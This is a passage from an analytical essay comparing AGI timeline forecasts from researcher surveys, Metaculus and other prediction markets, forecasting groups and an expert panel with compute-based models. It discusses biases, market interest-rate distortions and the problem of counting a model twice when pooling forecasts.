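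A newer poll suggests earlier dates, but it is weak evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. In this poll, AGI means AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than HLMI. Also, 52% of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which fits badly with such early dates unless they expect the breakthrough soon.

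Selection could make the surveys' forecasts too early or too late. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), who gave the 2023 response rate as 15%, argued that researchers unworried about AI may not have opened the invitation. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Both effects could make the forecasts too early. They could be too late because frontier companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so the fourth survey probably has too few of their staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs.

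A rough calculation suggests that including the missing lab staff would change the forecast only modestly. Suppose they had made up another tenth of the sample, and each had given HLMI a 90% chance by about 2040. The combined curve would then reach 50% only about two years earlier, because the 2023 curve gains nearly two percentage points a year before its median. Other checks also found modest effects. Going from two venues to six had no notable effect on opinion. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave HLMI dates 11 years earlier than the rest, so raising their share of the sample by 20 points would make the date about two years earlier.

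The last possibility is that the researchers are right and the models leave out something that will slow AI down. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, which supports the modellers' emphasis. But they thought training data and funding had mattered a lot too, and their fairly even spread of answers is evidence against the idea that cheap computing drives nearly everything. Open Philanthropy named data as the bottleneck missing from Davidson's model. The question may have confused people, though, since suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%.

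Lag and the disagreement about intellectual work seem the strongest of these explanations, because the evidence for each suggests an effect in the right direction and large enough to matter. Missing bottlenecks could be just as important, but a survey that asks for dates can't show whether they are.

### What to do with a survey

Surveys are most dependable as a check on a model. A modeller can compare the model's probability for some year with the range of individual answers and explain any large difference. On its current inputs, the Direct Approach gives an 85% chance of TAI by 2050, which is higher than roughly three quarters of respondents gave for full automation by 2048, with the two questions merged. Biological anchors gives 47%, which is within the middle half of answers. This doesn't make biological anchors the better model, but someone relying on the Direct Approach should be able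 to say why most researchers are wrong, for instance by pointing to their record of forecasting progress in coding.

A survey can also be included in the pool. Most respondents have probably never used a compute model, and they think several inputs matter about equally, which suggests that few of them derive their dates from such a model. Their errors should therefore overlap less with the models' errors than a second compute model's would, which justifies treating the survey as a separate family with its own weight. Epoch's staff gave the 2022 survey a weight of only 0.08, and that was within the pool of judgements.

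The wording of the survey question affects the combined forecast. Suppose a forecaster averages biological anchors and the Direct Approach to get 66% for 2050, and gives the 2023 survey a weight of 0.2. The combined forecast is 63% with the question about tasks, where the researchers' curve is at about 52%, and 57% with the question about occupations, where it is at about 20%. Averaging the two curves first gives 60% and avoids having to pick one. Only the latest of the four surveys should count, because much the same community was asked the same questions each time.

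Some forecasts are better made without the survey. Answers from December 2024 add little to a forecast for 2028, when the modeller can measure the growth of effective compute directly. It is also a mistake to adjust a model's inputs until its median matches the researchers' and then pool the two, because this counts the survey twice and makes its agreement with the model meaningless.

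## Comparing the models with forecasting platforms and expert panels

A survey records each researcher's opinion once. Forecasting platforms let people change their answers at any time, and a standing panel can ask the same people the same question again, so both should lag less behind events. Their forecasts still differ by nearly two decades. In July 2026, users of the platform Metaculus gave general AI even odds of arriving by October 2032. That spring, an expert panel had given 2050 for a kind of AGI that doesn't need a robot.

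### How each source reaches a single date

Anyone can enter a probability curve on Metaculus, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent entries. People who quote "the Metaculus date" usually mean the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires a single system to meet four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test and a robotics task. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets easier tests and has no robotics task. In July 2026, the median for this easier question was August 2028.

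80,000 Hours finds the harder definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the robotics requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do office work. But the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading instead of an averaging formula. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price serves as the probability, and people who stake more have more influence. Kalshi uses real money and Manifold uses play money. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* found about even odds of AGI before 2028 on Manifold and a forecast of mid-2030 on Metaculus, but the platforms had different rules for what counted as AGI.

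Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same conditions as the Metaculus question. In April 2026 its mean forecast was 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus forecast. Only 23 people had traded on it, and a few very late dates can make a mean later than the median. For example, if the four quarters of a distribution average 2027, 2030, 2036 and 2055, the mean is 2037 but the median is only about 2032.

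Samotsvety averages its members' forecasts. In 2026, 80,000 Hours was still quoting the group's January 2023 forecast as a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. That figure comes from Epoch's fitted curve, while the group's own average was 31%.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

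Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each year by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median without that assumption is about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

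The median also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. The typical expert's range, 2039 to 2065, does not include that disagreement.

Another problem is that some of the panel's questions ask what panelists will say, a practice that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises. Expecting 30% of panelists to describe progress as rapid is not the same as giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The AGI question avoids the worst of this because it asks for the probability of one event, a majority agreeing. But the majority could agree years late or too soon, and the forecast date includes that error.

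| Source | Latest value | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Manifold copy of the same question | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |
| Samotsvety | 50% by 2041 | January 2023 |
| Panel, experts | Median 2050 if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Panel, superforecasters | Median 2047 if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

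### Metaculus and the compute models since 2020

In 2020 the Metaculus forecast was almost two decades later than the biological anchors median. In 2022 it was 13 years earlier than the median.

| When | Metaculus, first general AI | Compute models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | Biological anchors 2052 |
| October 2022 | 2039 | Biological anchors 2052 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | Direct Approach 2029, Davidson 2043 |
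| August 2025 | July 2032 | Direct Approach 2029, Davidson 2043 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | AI Futures Model: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | AI Futures Model: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |

The AI Futures dates are for the Automated Coder, which should come before general AI, so a gap between the last two columns is expected. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI moved 30 months later, from about five years away to more than six. The median for the easier question also moved further away. In December 2024 it was October 2026, 22 months away, and in July 2026 it was 25 months away. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later in December 2025, but by April 2026 they had moved earlier by about a year and a half, while Metaculus hardly changed.

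Some of the Metaculus shift may reflect expectations about robots. In late 2025 the platform's median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, according to the essay on the panel's error, almost the same as the median for general AI that August. If forecasters expect the robot to come last, their date for general AI mostly reflects expected progress in robotics, which the compute models don't cover.

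New participants may explain another part of the shift. Between February and August 2025 the number of forecasters on the question rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and recent forecasts get more weight. The distribution also widened, with its 25% point moving 13 months later, its median 27 months and its 75% point 44 months.

Surveying the same people twice separates changes of mind from changes in a panel's membership. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both its first survey, in summer 2025, and the one in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Their expectations of AI's impact therefore rose slightly while the Metaculus dates moved later, although impact and arrival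 are different questions.

### What an average of different questions means

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website by Goodheart Labs, merges questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one forecast. In 2026 its median was 2031, close to the Direct Approach's 2029 and the roughly 2030 that Crox got from Davidson's model. Readers could take the similar dates as confirmation.

The questions have different answers, though, so the average depends on which ones are included. Averaging only the two Metaculus medians gives September 2030. That date is not a forecast for either milestone, since it falls about two years after the median for the easier one and two years before the median for the harder one. Adding the Manifold copy moves the average to mid-2032, even though the copy provides no new evidence about AI.

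Averaging the probabilities for each year instead gives a clearer result, the chance that a question picked at random from the list will have resolved "yes" by then. This is useful to someone who doesn't know which definition matters and whose doubts match the weights. A planner who cares about office jobs should drop the robot question. The average also hides the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, which is a forecast of how long AI will take to get from the easier tests to the harder ones.

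A dashboard is good at showing whether forecasts are moving earlier or later. If its questions stay fixed and the average moves a year earlier in a month, forecasters have changed their minds about something. The average is like a share index, which tracks a group of companies rather than the price of any one.

### How accurate these forecasts have been

The best evidence of forecasting skill covers less than a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Metaculus forecasts general AI more than six years from now, and no one has shown how much of this large advantage remains at that distance.

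AI questions also seem harder to forecast than most. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. In Simon M's test of 847 questions on all subjects, the community median scored 0.121.

The panel has mostly underestimated short-term progress in AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. Todd, a panelist who also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average answer. He found that superforecasters and the public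 had underestimated progress most, experts had done better, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

Panelists forecast similarly slow progress in spring 2026, when they were asked when AI would complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. At the 4 to 4.5 months per doubling that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, AI would get there in 10 or 11 months, in early 2027. METR added a model with a 3-hour record while the survey was still open, which fits the faster pace.

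These misses are a reason, though not a strong one, to expect the panel's AGI dates to be too late as well. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and TAI is defined by such effects. People who underestimate test scores may still be right about how slowly higher scores lead to economic change. The panel's definition of AGI, which must be met for every occupation, lies somewhere between test scores and economic change.

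Metaculus has also had one small test. In December 2024, its forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025. The question was still open after that date, as should happen with three out of four well-calibrated 25% forecasts.

### Why long-dated prices mislead

Prediction markets have a source of error that Metaculus doesn't, because a trader's money is tied up until the contract pays. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2030, the price is 10 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 3%. Betting against it costs 90 cents and returns an average of 97 cents three years later. That is 2.5% a year, less than a savings account may pay, so the trader doesn't bet and the price stays where it is. Small probabilities can therefore stay too high for years.

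The two sides of a contract also wait for different lengths of time. A contract on AGI before 2040 pays the "yes" side when AGI arrives, but the "no" side has to wait until 2040. Take a true probability of 50%, an average arrival six years from now if it comes in time, and an interest rate of 5%:

value of "yes" = 0.5 / 1.05^6 = 0.37

value of "no" = 0.5 / 1.05^14 = 0.25

The two sides offer the same return when the price is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.25), or about 60%, which is ten points above the probability every trader believes. An exchange can remove most of this error by paying interest on open positions. Interest can't remove the opposite error, which occurs because traders who expect AGI to make money worthless, or to kill them, see no point in betting on it.

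Short-dated prices are less affected because traders get their money back quickly and can bet again. The Hindustan Times report describes a developer at the forecasting startup Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. He may have been lucky, but nobody could reinvest winnings that quickly with contracts that pay in 2040.

Interest rates don't distort Metaculus forecasts, but its question on general AI closes in 2199, so a careless forecast may go unpenalized for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes both markets and Metaculus for covering few questions and for rules whose exact wording often decides the outcome. AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions, could cover many more. Their accuracy on unusual questions is still unknown, though, and the forecasts of an AI that reads the published models would overlap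 with those models.

### Does agreement with the models count twice?

Many of the people behind these forecasts know the compute models well. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety and also built the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. According to the essay on the panel's error, Metaculus draws heavily on the online communities in which Cotra's and Davidson's reports circulated. If Metaculus's date is close to a model's, that may be because its forecasters read the model.

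Adding both to one pool then gives the model more weight than anyone intended. Suppose platform forecasters give a compute model a share s of their final judgement, and someone pools the platform with that model, giving the model a weight of w:

model's total weight = w + (1 − w) × s

If the model has a weight of s = 0.4 in the forecasters' judgement and w = 0.5 in the final average, it has 70% of the total weight. For example, if the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and everything else the forecasters know points to 10%, their judgement is 0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 10%, or 29%. Averaging that with the model gives 43%, and the extra 14 points come from counting the model twice.

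Nobody has measured s, but the dates in the table show that it is below 1, since the Metaculus forecast moved to a later date in 2025 while the Direct Approach stayed at 2029. The expert panel's forecast is too far from those of all the current compute models to be copied from them, though the panel's members may have read the models and rejected them.

Forecasts that respond to the same news tend to move together, much as forecasts that share a model do. In November 2026, after METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several others who revised their dates because of the same report. He thought some of them were overreacting and kept his own probability for 2027 below 50%.

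Someone who accepts all this might answer that pooling the models with the forecasts was a mistake. On this view, a forecaster's final judgement is the intended output and already gives the models whatever weight the forecaster thinks they deserve, so averaging them in again only undoes the forecasters' work. Pooling today's Metaculus date with the biological anchors median of 2052, for instance, would bring back an estimate of algorithmic progress that forecasters have had years to discard. Epoch's staff also treated their own model as evidence for a judgement. As Hadshar points out, the Direct Approach's default output extrapolates past trends and isn't the staff's all-things-considered view.

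This argument is convincing on the arithmetic, and it is a good reason to keep the two kinds of forecast in separate pools, as Epoch AI did. It is a weaker reason to trust the final judgement. Metaculus forecasters don't have to explain their entries, so readers can't tell whether they considered the models. The panel is better in this respect because its members write down their reasons, and Murphy and colleagues have analysed 1.7 million words of them. But the panel has underestimated progress on most near-term questions, so it may have given the models too little weight. Readers who think so will want to move its dates earlier.

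A reader can adjust the platform and panel forecasts without counting evidence twice by using only evidence the forecasters left out or couldn't have known. METR's November report qualifies because it came after the July Metaculus medians and the panel's spring answers. The adjustment is no longer justified once the forecasters have updated on that evidence. It also has to account for the fact that Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the platform and the panel include that possibility. If Lifland and colleagues' chance for 2027 were 60%, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, the comparable figure would be 45%.

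A difference in definitions can also justify changing a forecast. Someone who starts from October 2032 but doesn't require robotics has a reason to choose an earlier date, and can argue about how much earlier. Averaging in the Direct Approach would also make the date earlier, but without a reason that anyone could check.
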